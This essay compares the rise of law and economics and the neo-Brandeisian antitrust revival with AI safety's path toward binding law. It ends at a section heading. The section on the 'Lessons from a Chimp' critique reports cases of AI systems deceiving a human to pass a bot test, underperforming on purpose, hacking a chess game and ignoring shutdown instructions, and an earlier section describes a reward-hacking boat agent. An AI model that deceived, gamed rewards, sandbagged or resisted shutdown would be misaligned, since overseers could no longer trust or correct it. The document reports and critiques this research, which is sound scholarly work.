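# How technical AI safety ideas become binding rules: lessons from law and economics and the neo-Brandeisian antitrust revival

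## Law and economics, the antitrust revival and AI safety in outline

Law and economics is a school of legal thought that judges rules by their effects on incentives and economic efficiency. It developed at the University of Chicago in the mid-twentieth century. Its early antitrust wing, the Chicago School, persuaded American courts and officials to leave most mergers and most large companies alone. The neo-Brandeisian movement set out to undo that result. It is named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who distrusted concentrated private power. The movement's members hold that such power does harm even where prices stay low. In 2021 several of them took charge of federal antitrust policy.

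Law and economics and the antitrust revival both began with a few people whom most of the legal profession ignored. The AI safety community started out much the same way. It consists of the researchers, non-profits, company teams, funders and advocates who work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It would like some of its ideas to become law, and a few already have.

### What makes a rule binding

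A rule is binding when some body can make a person or company obey it. Statutes, regulations, court doctrines and enforceable codes all qualify. Someone with legal authority must have adopted the rule, and it must tell an identifiable party what to do. Someone else, such as an agency, prosecutor or private plaintiff, must be able to bring a violation before a body that can impose fines, forbid conduct or award damages. A company's public promise to test its products is ordinarily not binding because no one can enforce it. Consumer protection law may apply if the company breaks the promise while still advertising it, but the company can usually withdraw the promise first.

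Ideas from technical fields tend to become law in stages. A researcher publishes a paper that describes a danger and perhaps a way to measure it. Somebody turns the paper into a proposal, which has to specify who must act, when, and how an outsider would know whether they had, all of which a paper can leave open. Companies or governments then adopt the proposal as a pledge, which is fairly easy to make and shows that the proposal can work in practice. Finally, a legislature or regulator writes the pledge into law and gives somebody the power to enforce it.

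Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities followed this path closely. Researchers proposed the tests in papers, and leading developers began writing them into voluntary policies in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to do so.

Many ideas stall before they become binding rules, and some skip a stage. The lawyer Robert Bork published his theory of antitrust in 1978, and the Supreme Court cited it a year later. Companies didn't have to pledge to follow the theory first, because the Court was interpreting a statute that had existed since 1890.

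### The support structure

Political scientist Charles Epp coined the phrase "support structure" while trying to explain a change in the United States Supreme Court. In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), he reported that individual rights other than property rights were the subject of less than 10 percent of the Court's decisions in the mid-1930s and almost 70 percent by the late 1960s. The usual explanations were the Bill of Rights, liberal judges, or a public that had learned to think in terms of rights. Epp thought each was partly right, but that even together they were incomplete, because "cases do not arrive in supreme courts as if by magic."

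Litigation is slow and expensive, and constitutional law moves in small steps, so a single victory changes little. The Supreme Court also tends to wait to take a case until the issue has come up many times in lower courts. Somebody therefore has to finance a long series of lawsuits with the same aim. An individual plaintiff has little reason to do so, because a new constitutional right benefits everyone, while the damages in any one case, at least in the early years, rarely covered the cost of winning it. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages stayed away for the same reason. Large businesses could afford to litigate on this scale, and for a long time they had constitutional law mostly to themselves. Ordinary claimants lacked what Epp called the support structure for legal mobilization: rights-advocacy organisations, lawyers willing and able to take such cases, sources of money and,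 in some countries, government agencies that enforce rights.

His opening example is *Monroe v. Pape*. In October 1958 Chicago police broke into the home of James and Flossie Monroe without a warrant, and in 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the family to sue the officers in federal court. The case had organized support. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already paid for a study of secret detention in the city, which found that police held more than half of the people they arrested for over seventeen hours without charge. Justice William Douglas asked for a copy, cited it in a speech, and later wrote the Court's opinion. One of the ACLU's leading lawyers took the lead in writing the Monroes' brief. Civil rights lawyers kept litigating until 1978, when the Court made cities liable as well as their officers.

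To test the idea, Epp compared the United States, Canada, India and Britain between 1960 and 1990. India had had a bill of rights since 1950 and, by the late 1970s, Supreme Court justices who were eager to expand rights, yet no rights revolution followed. Epp attributes this to a weak support structure, since Indian lawyers practised alone and the country had almost no foundations that financed public interest groups. Britain had no bill of rights and conservative judges, yet rights gained some ground there. Four countries are a small sample, but Epp claims only that a support structure gets claimants onto a court's agenda, where judges still decide who wins.

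Steven Teles, another political scientist, applied the concept to the American right, as both Balkin (2009), in *What Teles Can Tell Us About Constitutional Change*, and Hollis-Brusky (2011), in *Support Structures and Constitutional Change*, point out. In the 1970s conservatives were winning elections, but the law hardly changed. Teles (2008), in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, explained that liberals held most of the law schools, professional associations and activist parts of the bar that supply courts with ideas, people and cases, so conservatives had to build their own. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer, writes that this required a supply of reliable candidates for the bench, litigators to bring cases before them, think tanks to work out which cases to bring, and sympathisers in journalism and the universities who would stay committed over the long term. He estimates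 that it takes about twenty-five years to develop a Supreme Court justice.

Teles added respectability, a factor that Epp had treated only lightly. In *Response*, Teles (2009) observes that before people weigh an idea on its merits, they judge whether it is one that responsible professionals hold or one that cranks hold. Part of an organisation's work is to move its ideas from the second group to the first. His larger claim is that public demand for legal change achieves little without a supply of trained people and institutions to carry it out. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, regards this as the most important finding of Teles's book.

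The organisations Epp studied existed mainly to bring lawsuits, while those Teles studied also had to produce professors, judges and acceptable opinions. Applying the concept to AI safety broadens it further to include the people who draft bills, advise regulators and run the tests that a law might require.

### Problems, proposals and politics

Support structures take decades to build, but political attention can come and go within months. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how American policymakers choose what to work on, offered an account of the timing in a 1984 book. He divided policymaking into three streams. The first is problems, the conditions that people have come to think the government should address. The second is proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and redraft whether or not anybody in power is listening. The third is politics, which covers elections,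 the public mood and changes of personnel.

Kingdon's three streams need not follow the order in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and pick the best one, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain. Attention often shifts to a new problem before anyone has had time to work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already. Kingdon called the moment when all three streams meet a window of opportunity: people are paying attention, a workable proposal is ready, and policymakers have both a motive and a chance to adopt it. Most windows close before anybody uses them. Even an open window only makes a law more likely, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*.

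People who try to join the streams are called policy entrepreneurs. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. It also lists stability among the limitations of Kingdon's framework. Streams and windows explain sudden change well, but they are less useful for explaining long periods in which one group of experts controls how everyone else understands an issue. American antitrust went through such a period from about 1980 to 2015, when the experts in control came from, or had learned from, the Chicago School.

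### Law and economics from Chicago to the Reagan administration

Few lawyers before 1960 thought economics had much to offer them outside specialties such as antitrust. The exceptions clustered at Chicago, where the economist Aaron Director joined the law faculty in 1946. In an antitrust course he taught with Edward Levi, Director asked what a company stood to gain from practices that courts condemned as monopolistic. He often concluded that a practice had some efficient purpose and that the courts had misread it. He founded the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 1958 (Mayeux, *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"*).

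Two years later the journal published Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost", which most histories treat as the founding text of the modern field. One of Coase's examples is a rancher whose cattle wander into a neighbour's crops. If the two could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the same number of cattle whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage, because the one whose use of the land was worth more could afford to buy the other out. The legal rule would only determine who paid whom. In practice bargaining has costs, so legal rules affect how much gets produced, and one can compare them by their economic results. Richard Posner, who joined the Chicago faculty in 1969, applied this approach to most areas of law in *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973). Henry Manne, a law professor who was good at raising money, meanwhile ran economics courses for other law professors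 and later for federal judges.

Adherents of law and economics thought existing antitrust law was incoherent. The Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914 banned monopolisation and anticompetitive mergers in very general terms, and courts had come to read them strictly. In the early 1960s, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Brown Shoe* that a merger giving one company about 2 percent of the nation's shoe outlets was unlawful, according to a 2017 history of antitrust in the political magazine Washington Monthly.

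Bork, then a law professor at Yale, attacked decisions of this kind in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that courts were pursuing two conflicting aims, low prices for consumers and protection for small businesses. Shielding a small shop from a more efficient rival keeps prices up, and Bork saw no principled way for a judge to trade one aim against the other. He concluded that judges should pursue only the first. Lawyers call this doctrine the consumer welfare standard. It holds that antitrust law should condemn only conduct that harms consumers, chiefly through price, output or quality. His critics reply that Congress wanted both aims and deliberately left the courts to balance them.

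In 1979 the Supreme Court adopted Bork's description of the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". Bork himself gave most of the credit to new justices, several of whom Richard Nixon had appointed. Ronald Reagan, elected in 1980, put the law professor William Baxter in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department and the economist James Miller in charge of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1981. Both men shared the Chicago outlook. New merger guidelines followed in 1982. Baxter's appointment came twenty-one years after Coase's article, and for the next three decades neither party tried hard to return to the earlier approach.

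### The neo-Brandeisians from 2010 to 2025

Barry Lynn did more than anyone to reopen the question, though he was neither a lawyer nor an economist. He was editing a business magazine in 1999 when an earthquake in Taiwan interrupted the supply of semiconductors, nearly all of which came from the island, and he concluded that concentrated industries were dangerously fragile. In 2010 Lynn and the journalist Phillip Longman published an article in Washington Monthly on why the American economy had added no net jobs in a decade. They blamed corporate consolidation, arguing that a monopolist can raise prices instead of hiring. The following year Lynn found funding for Open Markets, a small research group at the think tank New America, where his first hire was Lina Khan, a recent graduate.

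The magazine took part in these events, so its history focuses on what its own contributors did, but it also openly describes how slowly the idea spread. The economist Paul Krugman wrote approvingly of the argument in the *New York Times* in 2012, but other prominent writers mostly ignored it. By 2015 economists close to the Obama administration were treating monopoly profits as a cause of inequality, and in April 2016 the president's Council of Economic Advisers published a brief warning of declining competition. Senator Elizabeth Warren gave a speech in June 2016 that drew heavily on the work of Lynn's group, but newspapers barely covered it. Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign had promised action on concentration in an op-ed the year before but hardly returned to the subject, in part because her advisers never worked out how to explain it to voters.

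In Kingdon's terms, the problem and at least the outline of a proposal were available by the middle of 2016, but the politics was missing. The Democrats' defeat that November created the political opening. Party leaders went looking for an economic message, and in many of the offices they visited somebody was already talking about monopoly. In January 2017 the *Yale Law Journal* published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" by Khan, by then a law student. The paper argued that a company could threaten competition while keeping its prices low, so a test based on prices would miss the danger. In July the Democrats' congressional leaders put a section on monopolies into their new economic programme. A month later New America dismissed Lynn's team after a quarrel involving Google, one of its donors, and the story made the front page of the *New York Times*.

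None of this began to change rules until 2021, eleven years after the article on jobs. That year, President Joe Biden brought the law professor Tim Wu into the White House to work on competition policy, made Khan chair of the FTC and chose Jonathan Kanter, a lawyer who had opposed the big technology companies, to run the Justice Department's antitrust division. Khan had chaired the FTC for about three and a half years when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave the post to Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner. The Chicago School's allies, by comparison, had twelve years of Republican presidents after 1980 to establish themselves.

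### Alignment research and the first AI safety laws

Alignment research, the technical core of AI safety, studies how to make an AI system pursue what its designers and users want, and how to find out whether it does. This is difficult because engineers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

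The toy boat's mistake is funny and easy to see, but alignment researchers worry about systems that do work too complex for people to check, or that behave well only while somebody is watching. Some researchers look for better training signals. Others try to read a model's internal workings (interpretability) or design tests for deception and dangerous skills. The subject overlaps with ordinary engineering, since companies also want their products to do what customers ask, but the two differ on how much evidence is needed before building something more capable.

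Until about 2022, many machine-learning researchers thought work on AI safety was premature. Andrew Ng, a prominent one, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI at only a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 several heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Worrying about AI no longer marked a person as a crank, which is the kind of change in standing Teles had in mind.

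It is hard to say how much of the growth came from deliberate organising. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, credits recruitment and training programmes with a large part of it. It cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, in which over 60 percent of several hundred respondents named a specific programme of this kind among the most important influences on their choice of path. But 80,000 Hours runs one of these programmes, Coefficient Giving funds them, and the survey covered only people who had joined the field.

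Few binding laws target severe risks from advanced AI, and all are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later; it took effect in January 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for the largest models, took effect the same month. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. These laws mostly require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to assess risks, disclose how they handle them and report serious incidents. A federal statute could still preempt, or displace, the two American state laws.

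### Why compare them, and where the comparison breaks down

The law and economics movement set out to shrink antitrust enforcement and the neo-Brandeisians set out to revive it, in the same country and through the same agencies and statutes. Any organising habits they share are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the left or the right, which makes them worth comparing with those of AI safety, a movement whose politics are less settled. Each antitrust movement also spent years with an idea that specialists considered eccentric, and each reached office through an election it had done little to decide. AI safety advocates have also had their ideas considered eccentric, and they could easily reach office in the same way.

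Speed is harder to compare. AI safety went from a few dozen people in 2017 to California's statute in eight years, which looks quick beside law and economics. But Baxter and Khan took over agencies that could immediately sue a company or challenge a merger, while the AI laws so far mostly impose duties to assess and disclose.

The clearest limit of the comparison is the legal text each movement had to work with. Bork and Khan argued over how to read statutes that Congress had passed long before, in language loose enough to support either reading. A movement in that position can win without a vote in Congress if judges accept its interpretation or an agency head brings different cases under the same statutes. Bork could therefore write, in effect, for the nine members of the Supreme Court. The rights lawyers Epp studied had the same advantage because they could rely on a constitution.

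AI safety advocates had almost no statute to reinterpret. Negligence and consumer protection law apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses, but before the recent laws a developer had no general legal duty to test a new model for dangerous capabilities or to publish what it would do about the results. Advocates therefore needed a new law, which requires a legislative majority, a definition of who is covered, and an official with the staff to enforce it. Opponents can defeat the effort at every step. In California, SB 1047 passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it.

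New laws also have the advantage that a legislature can write in a specific number, such as the amount of computation that brings a model within a law's scope, without anyone having to persuade judges to accept a theory. Other terms in the same laws, such as "catastrophic risk", are less precise. Companies and regulators will argue over them, mostly through lawyers, much as they have argued over "competition" since 1890. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety work, that the field's programmes will train around 2,000 fellows in research in 2026 and only around 300 in everything else.

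## Scholarship that gives an idea standing

Most of the people now entering AI safety are training to do research, so the field won't run short of papers, but officials may not be able to rely on them. A judge has to justify a ruling in a written opinion that a higher court may scrutinize. An agency has to defend a regulation when a company sues to stop it, and a legislator has to explain a bill to colleagues who would rather not vote on it. Each of them takes a personal risk in adopting a new idea, and can reduce that risk by citing books and articles by people whose judgment the profession already trusts. Even if some of that work is wrong and the official has read little of it, a critic then has to rebut a whole literature, which is harder than dismissing one official's hunch.

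Lawyers and scientists differ in how they decide what to trust. Students edit most American law reviews, so an article's standing depends a good deal on where its author teaches and which school's students accepted it. Scientists rely more on peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before it is published. Since 1993, federal judges deciding whether to admit an expert's testimony have asked, among other things, whether the expert's method has been peer reviewed and how often it produces errors. The two antitrust movements mainly had to persuade lawyers and economists. AI safety researchers also have to persuade experimental scientists, because many of their proposals rest on experiments.

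### Law and economics: one method for every field

Mayeux notes that Chicago's law faculty had included a strong group of economically minded professors since the 1930s, decades before most lawyers took an interest in economics. Ronald Coase later described himself as "Saint Paul to Aaron Director's Christ". Director wrote little, and his influence might have ended with his own students. The *Journal of Law and Economics* gave the group somewhere to publish, so professors at other universities could cite the work, answer it and assign it in class.

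Richard Posner's 1973 textbook reached further, since a professor anywhere could teach from it. Posner took subjects that law students already had to learn, such as property, contracts and accidents, and asked what behavior each rule encouraged. In a 1947 negligence case about a runaway barge, for example, Judge Learned Hand had suggested that a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a $100 repair would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 accident. The expected loss is $500, so an owner who doesn't make the repair is careless. Posner argued that much of negligence law followed this logic, even when judges explained their decisions in other terms.

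The formula holds a company liable only when precautions are cheap, so it doesn't consistently favour either political side. Coase's point about the costs of bargaining can likewise support regulating a polluter or leaving one alone, depending on the facts. Scholars who disliked Chicago's conclusions could therefore use its method. Guido Calabresi, a liberal at Yale, was working out an economic theory of accident law at about the same time as Coase. Cass Sunstein later used behavioural economics to defend government policies that nudge people toward choices that are good for them. Steven Teles found that many of the field's most prestigious practitioners were "quite liberal", although conservative foundations, later including the Olin Foundation, paid for much of the early growth. Because the group was politically mixed, a judge could cite its work without seeming to take a side.

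The method also spread by provoking specialists to respond. The legal scholar Douglas Baird recalled that Posner would study a field such as family law for six weeks and then publish a couple of articles saying that everyone in it was completely wrong. The specialists would answer that they were "only 80 percent wrong". To defend the other 20 percent, they had to learn enough economics to argue back.

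Chicago had some luck with its timing. In the 1950s the leading legal scholars taught that judges should show restraint and decide cases on neutral principles. By the early 1970s younger professors had tired of this approach, and the legal historian Brad Snyder treats economics as one of several replacements they tried. Posner belonged to that generation and had strong credentials, having edited the *Harvard Law Review* and clerked at the Supreme Court. The historian Daniel Rodgers puts more weight on the economic turmoil of the 1970s, which made people in many disciplines curious about markets. Either account would explain why lawyers were looking for something new, and by then Chicago had a journal, a textbook and a faculty to offer them.

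The resulting agreement still held in 2007, when a bipartisan commission told Congress that the antitrust laws were sound and that courts, agencies and practitioners had properly settled on consumer welfare as their goal. Khan (2020), in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*, cites this report and a similar one from the American Bar Association a decade later as the peak of the consensus. In those years, questioning the consumer welfare standard was riskier for an official than applying it.

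### The neo-Brandeisians: reporting first

Most people qualified to write about antitrust had trained in the approach that Barry Lynn wanted to replace. In 2009, worn out after writing two books, Lynn decided to supervise a team that would produce magazine reporting instead of think-tank white papers. He wanted other names on the articles. Nearly all of them had carried his own, and he told Washington Monthly that readers could dismiss them with "Barry sees another monopoly!" Lina Khan wrote about independent chicken farmers. With Lynn and Phillip Longman, she also covered airline mergers and the falling rate at which Americans had started businesses since 1980. The article on new businesses inspired a Brookings Institution study that confirmed the decline.

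The reporting helped economists with a puzzle. Workers' share of national income was falling, but companies weren't investing more, as they should have been if machines were replacing workers. Growing monopoly power would account for both facts. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate, took up the idea in a 2012 column. He later explained that economists distrust a story that fits the data but doesn't resemble the world around them, and the articles described a world that people recognised.

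Krugman's column encouraged other economists to look for evidence. Jason Furman had argued in 2005 that liberals should celebrate Walmart for its low prices. By 2015 he chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and was among the economists blaming monopoly profits for inequality. John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, pooled studies of American mergers since 1985 and found that prices rose after more than 60 percent of them, by nearly 9 percent on average. *The Economist* calculated that two-thirds of corporate sectors had become more concentrated between 1997 and 2012.

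These findings are weaker than they look. Researchers tend to study mergers that already seem suspicious, so Kwoka's average may not hold for mergers in general. An industry can also become more concentrated nationally while shoppers in any one town keep as many choices as before. Still, officials worried about monopoly could now cite economists as well as journalists.

Legal scholarship was slower to appear. A few law professors had published on the subject, including Maurice Stucke, who argued in 2012 that antitrust should have goals besides efficiency. But when Elizabeth Warren's staff wanted help planning a dinner on antitrust in early 2016, they turned to Khan, who was in her second year of law school. Almost everyone else who knew the subject had trained as an antitrust lawyer in Robert Bork's terms.

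### The argument of "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox"

Khan's article gave the movement a long argument in a leading law review, which its journalism could not provide. The title played on the title of Bork's book. Bork had taught at Yale, where Khan was studying, and his portrait hung in the room where students took antitrust. Within a year the article drew more than 80,000 views, an extraordinary number for legal scholarship, especially by a student.

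Khan begins with Amazon, which had grown enormously while earning little profit. It kept prices low and spent heavily on expansion, and investors rewarded it anyway. Charging less than cost to drive out rivals can be illegal, but the Supreme Court had made this very hard to prove by requiring plaintiffs to show both that the price was below cost and that the company was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Following the Chicago School, the Court regarded such schemes as mostly irrational, because new competitors would appear as soon as prices went up.

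She then argues that the assumption fails for online platforms. Buyers and sellers attract each other, so early growth can be worth years of losses, particularly if investors are willing to pay for them. The company may also recover its losses from sources the court doesn't examine, such as other products or the merchants who sell through its site. Khan's best-known example is Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon, Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30 percent. Quidsi agreed to sell in 2010, and Amazon later scaled back its discounts.

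Khan then turns to companies that depend on Amazon while competing with it. Merchants use its marketplace, warehouses and delivery network, and Amazon can see which of their products sell well and offer its own versions. Because shoppers may enjoy low prices throughout, a test based mainly on prices and output would not detect a problem until the rivals had gone, and perhaps not even then. Khan concludes that the law should consider the structure of a market as well as its prices. One remedy she offers is to restore competition with stricter rules on below-cost pricing, mergers and expansion into neighbouring businesses. The other is to accept that a platform will dominate and regulate it like a railway or a utility, with a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

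Herbert Hovenkamp, one of the most respected antitrust scholars, agreed that enforcement had become too lax. But he warned that protecting small businesses and workers as well as consumers "would drive the economy back into the Stone Age". He thought the mid-century boom had happened despite strict antitrust policy. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard add that it already covers quality, innovation and future prices. They think a court could relax the rules on below-cost pricing without abandoning the standard. They also repeat Bork's complaint that a judge with several goals can justify almost any result, so companies can't tell what is legal.

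Khan answered several of these points in 2020. She separates the Chicago School's factual claims about how markets behave from its view of what antitrust is for. Better economics can correct the factual claims, but it cannot settle whether the law should also limit private power. To address the worry about unpredictable judges, she would rely on them less and have agencies write general rules to supplement or largely replace case-by-case decisions. Stucke and Marshall Steinbaum instead proposed an "effective competition" standard that courts could apply. In response to the Stone Age criticism, Khan notes that checking private power doesn't always require breaking companies up or promoting competition, since regulation can do it too.

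Neither side has won this argument on the merits. Hovenkamp's point about the cost to consumers is largely empirical, and Khan's reply about the law's purpose doesn't address it. But Khan's article made the question respectable. By 2020 she was writing in the *Harvard Law Review* and could list about a dozen scholarly works on her side. Tim Wu wrote his short book *The Curse of Bigness* for general readers because he thought winning over academics and practitioners would not be enough. The movement had been publishing many law-review articles for only a few years when its members took office in 2021, whereas the Chicago school had been publishing for more than twenty years before 1981.

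### AI safety's own channels

Alignment research also began outside the universities, and much of it stayed there. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and attracted readers largely through online writing. The field had a few early allies in universities, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Until quite recently, most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Krueger was speaking to the news site Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is nonetheless mostly critical.

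AI safety researchers now publish through preprints, papers posted online before any formal review, and through forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the work comes from non-profits like Apollo Research and Redwood Research or from the companies that build the models. Publishing this way is faster than going through conferences, which take about three months at best to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Conference review also has serious problems, since overworked academics increasingly leave it to chatbots. Machine-learning researchers of every kind have turned to preprints for these reasons.

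Access to models is the other main advantage. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department could afford. Developers also keep their best systems closed to outsiders. Anyone who wants to study how such a model behaves during training practically has to work at the company that trains it, although some employees report having little more access than academics do.

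That access comes with restrictions on what researchers can say, so officials who rely on company research see only what the company chose to release. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most of their comments concerned appearances rather than scientific quality. The same person said that optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous account of one company, but any developer that reviews research on its own products has the same incentive to protect its image.

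Independent researchers have different problems. When Krueger asked some of them why they avoided academic venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of models keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore the academic literature. The Alignment Forum admits people only after existing members trust them, even if they work on alignment professionally. A forum discussion may be quicker and more careful than a conference review, but a legislator's staff can't tell whether it is.

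Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions by systems already in use. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two.

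The divide may be less sharp than those figures suggest. By Roytburg and Miller's own classification, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had worked on both sides. The study also leaves out preprints, where much AI safety work appears. But the split matters for standing, because a legislator looking for university experts on AI may well find ethics researchers first. Some of them think talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers often find the recommendations of ethics research too general to build into a system.

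### The ape-language critique

In July 2025 a sharper criticism came from inside government. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the kind of official body that AI safety researchers most need to persuade. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want.

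Those attempts at first seemed a great success. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

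Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, a frequent lack of control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated descriptions of results. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired and deceived a human worker to get past a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In a study of models that deliberately underperform, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to do so, which mainly shows that models follow instructions. The critics accept the finding, from a study of cheating at chess, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and some of those may just have been bad play.

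Their complaint about theory concerns experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down. It sounds alarming if the model sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. But a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous. Running the harmless version would show how much of the effect comes from the shutdown scenario.

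They also note that the papers come mostly from a small, close-knit group who expect very powerful AI soon and may therefore see what they fear. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had passed formal peer review. They say repeatedly that the evidence has to be good because scheming may be a real danger.

Researchers who ran some of the criticised experiments accepted much of this, including the need for better controls. One replied that the right standard depends on what an experiment is for. Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires a control group, but one clear failure is enough to disprove a company's claim that its model always follows its rules, and some of the artificial scenarios were meant to test such a claim. The same researcher defended describing models in terms of beliefs and goals, partly because lay readers would otherwise find the papers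 much harder to follow, and also thought such language accurate, since a model can play a character that has beliefs and goals. A commenter added that nobody can define deception without referring to beliefs, because deceiving people means trying to make them believe something you do not believe yourself.

The difference between the two kinds of experiment also matters for law. A single well-documented failure can justify making companies test for a problem and report what they find. It is much weaker support for banning a model or fining its maker, because a court would want to know how likely the harm was in ordinary use.

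In 2026 a group of alignment researchers started a peer-reviewed journal to fill part of the gap. Its editors include professors at MIT and Stanford. It plans to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper, and to print a reviewer's own summary of strengths and weaknesses beside each article. However, the journal favours theory and will reject tests of what models can do unless they come with a conceptual advance. It is also unlikely to take papers on governance for now. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which legislators have relied on most, will mostly have to be reviewed elsewhere.

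### Law schools and universities since 2023

Interest in AI safety has grown quickly at universities. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work, calls it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Lawyers took up the subject later. In August 2023, more than twenty legal scholars and other specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and several of them published a research agenda in March 2024.

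Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* that alignment is a version of a problem lawyers know well, how to get an agent to act for the person it is supposed to serve. They list questions for almost every field of law, including whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would count as a taking of private property that the government must compensate, whether an agreement among companies to pause development would break antitrust law, and who pays when a system that nobody is using causes harm. Law and economics had a similar breadth, but it offered a method, while these scholars offer a subject. A tax professor can therefore ignore AI safety, whereas family lawyers had to answer Posner when he told them they had misunderstood family law.

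The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, is the clearest example of growth. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, and its staff grew from 20 to 28. It published an article in the *Fordham Law Review* on "law-following AI", the idea that developers should build systems to refuse illegal actions, and its director is an assistant professor at Cambridge. Application numbers mostly measure interest among students and young professionals, but it is established professors who confer standing. There is some sign that they are interested too, since *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has thirty-two authors, many of them legal academics.

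A few scholars appear throughout this work. Yonathan Arbel leads an AI safety initiative at Alabama, according to the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*. In September 2025, he and Peter Salib of the University of Houston introduced students to the subject and discussed careers at Harvard Law School's lunch talk *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025). Salib helps direct the Center for Law & AI Risk and holds posts at the Center for AI Safety, LawAI and the research group Forethought, according to Forethought's *Peter Salib*.

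Chicago also started with a handful of people, but they were on the same faculty and had their own journal. Arbel, Salib and a third professor, Kevin Frazier, each taught at a different school when they sought money for a law-review symposium on AI safety through Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. They named one main risk in their proposal, that no leading law review would be interested.

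## Teaching judges, legislators and officials

A published article helps officials only if they can understand it. Few federal judges in the 1970s knew any microeconomics, so Henry Manne set out to teach them in person. By 1990 about 40 percent of sitting federal judges had taken his two-week course, and economists have since tried to measure how it changed their rulings. Universities now offer courses on AI to congressional staff. The best-known course lasts three days and covers a subject on which experts still disagree.

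### The Economics Institute for Federal Judges

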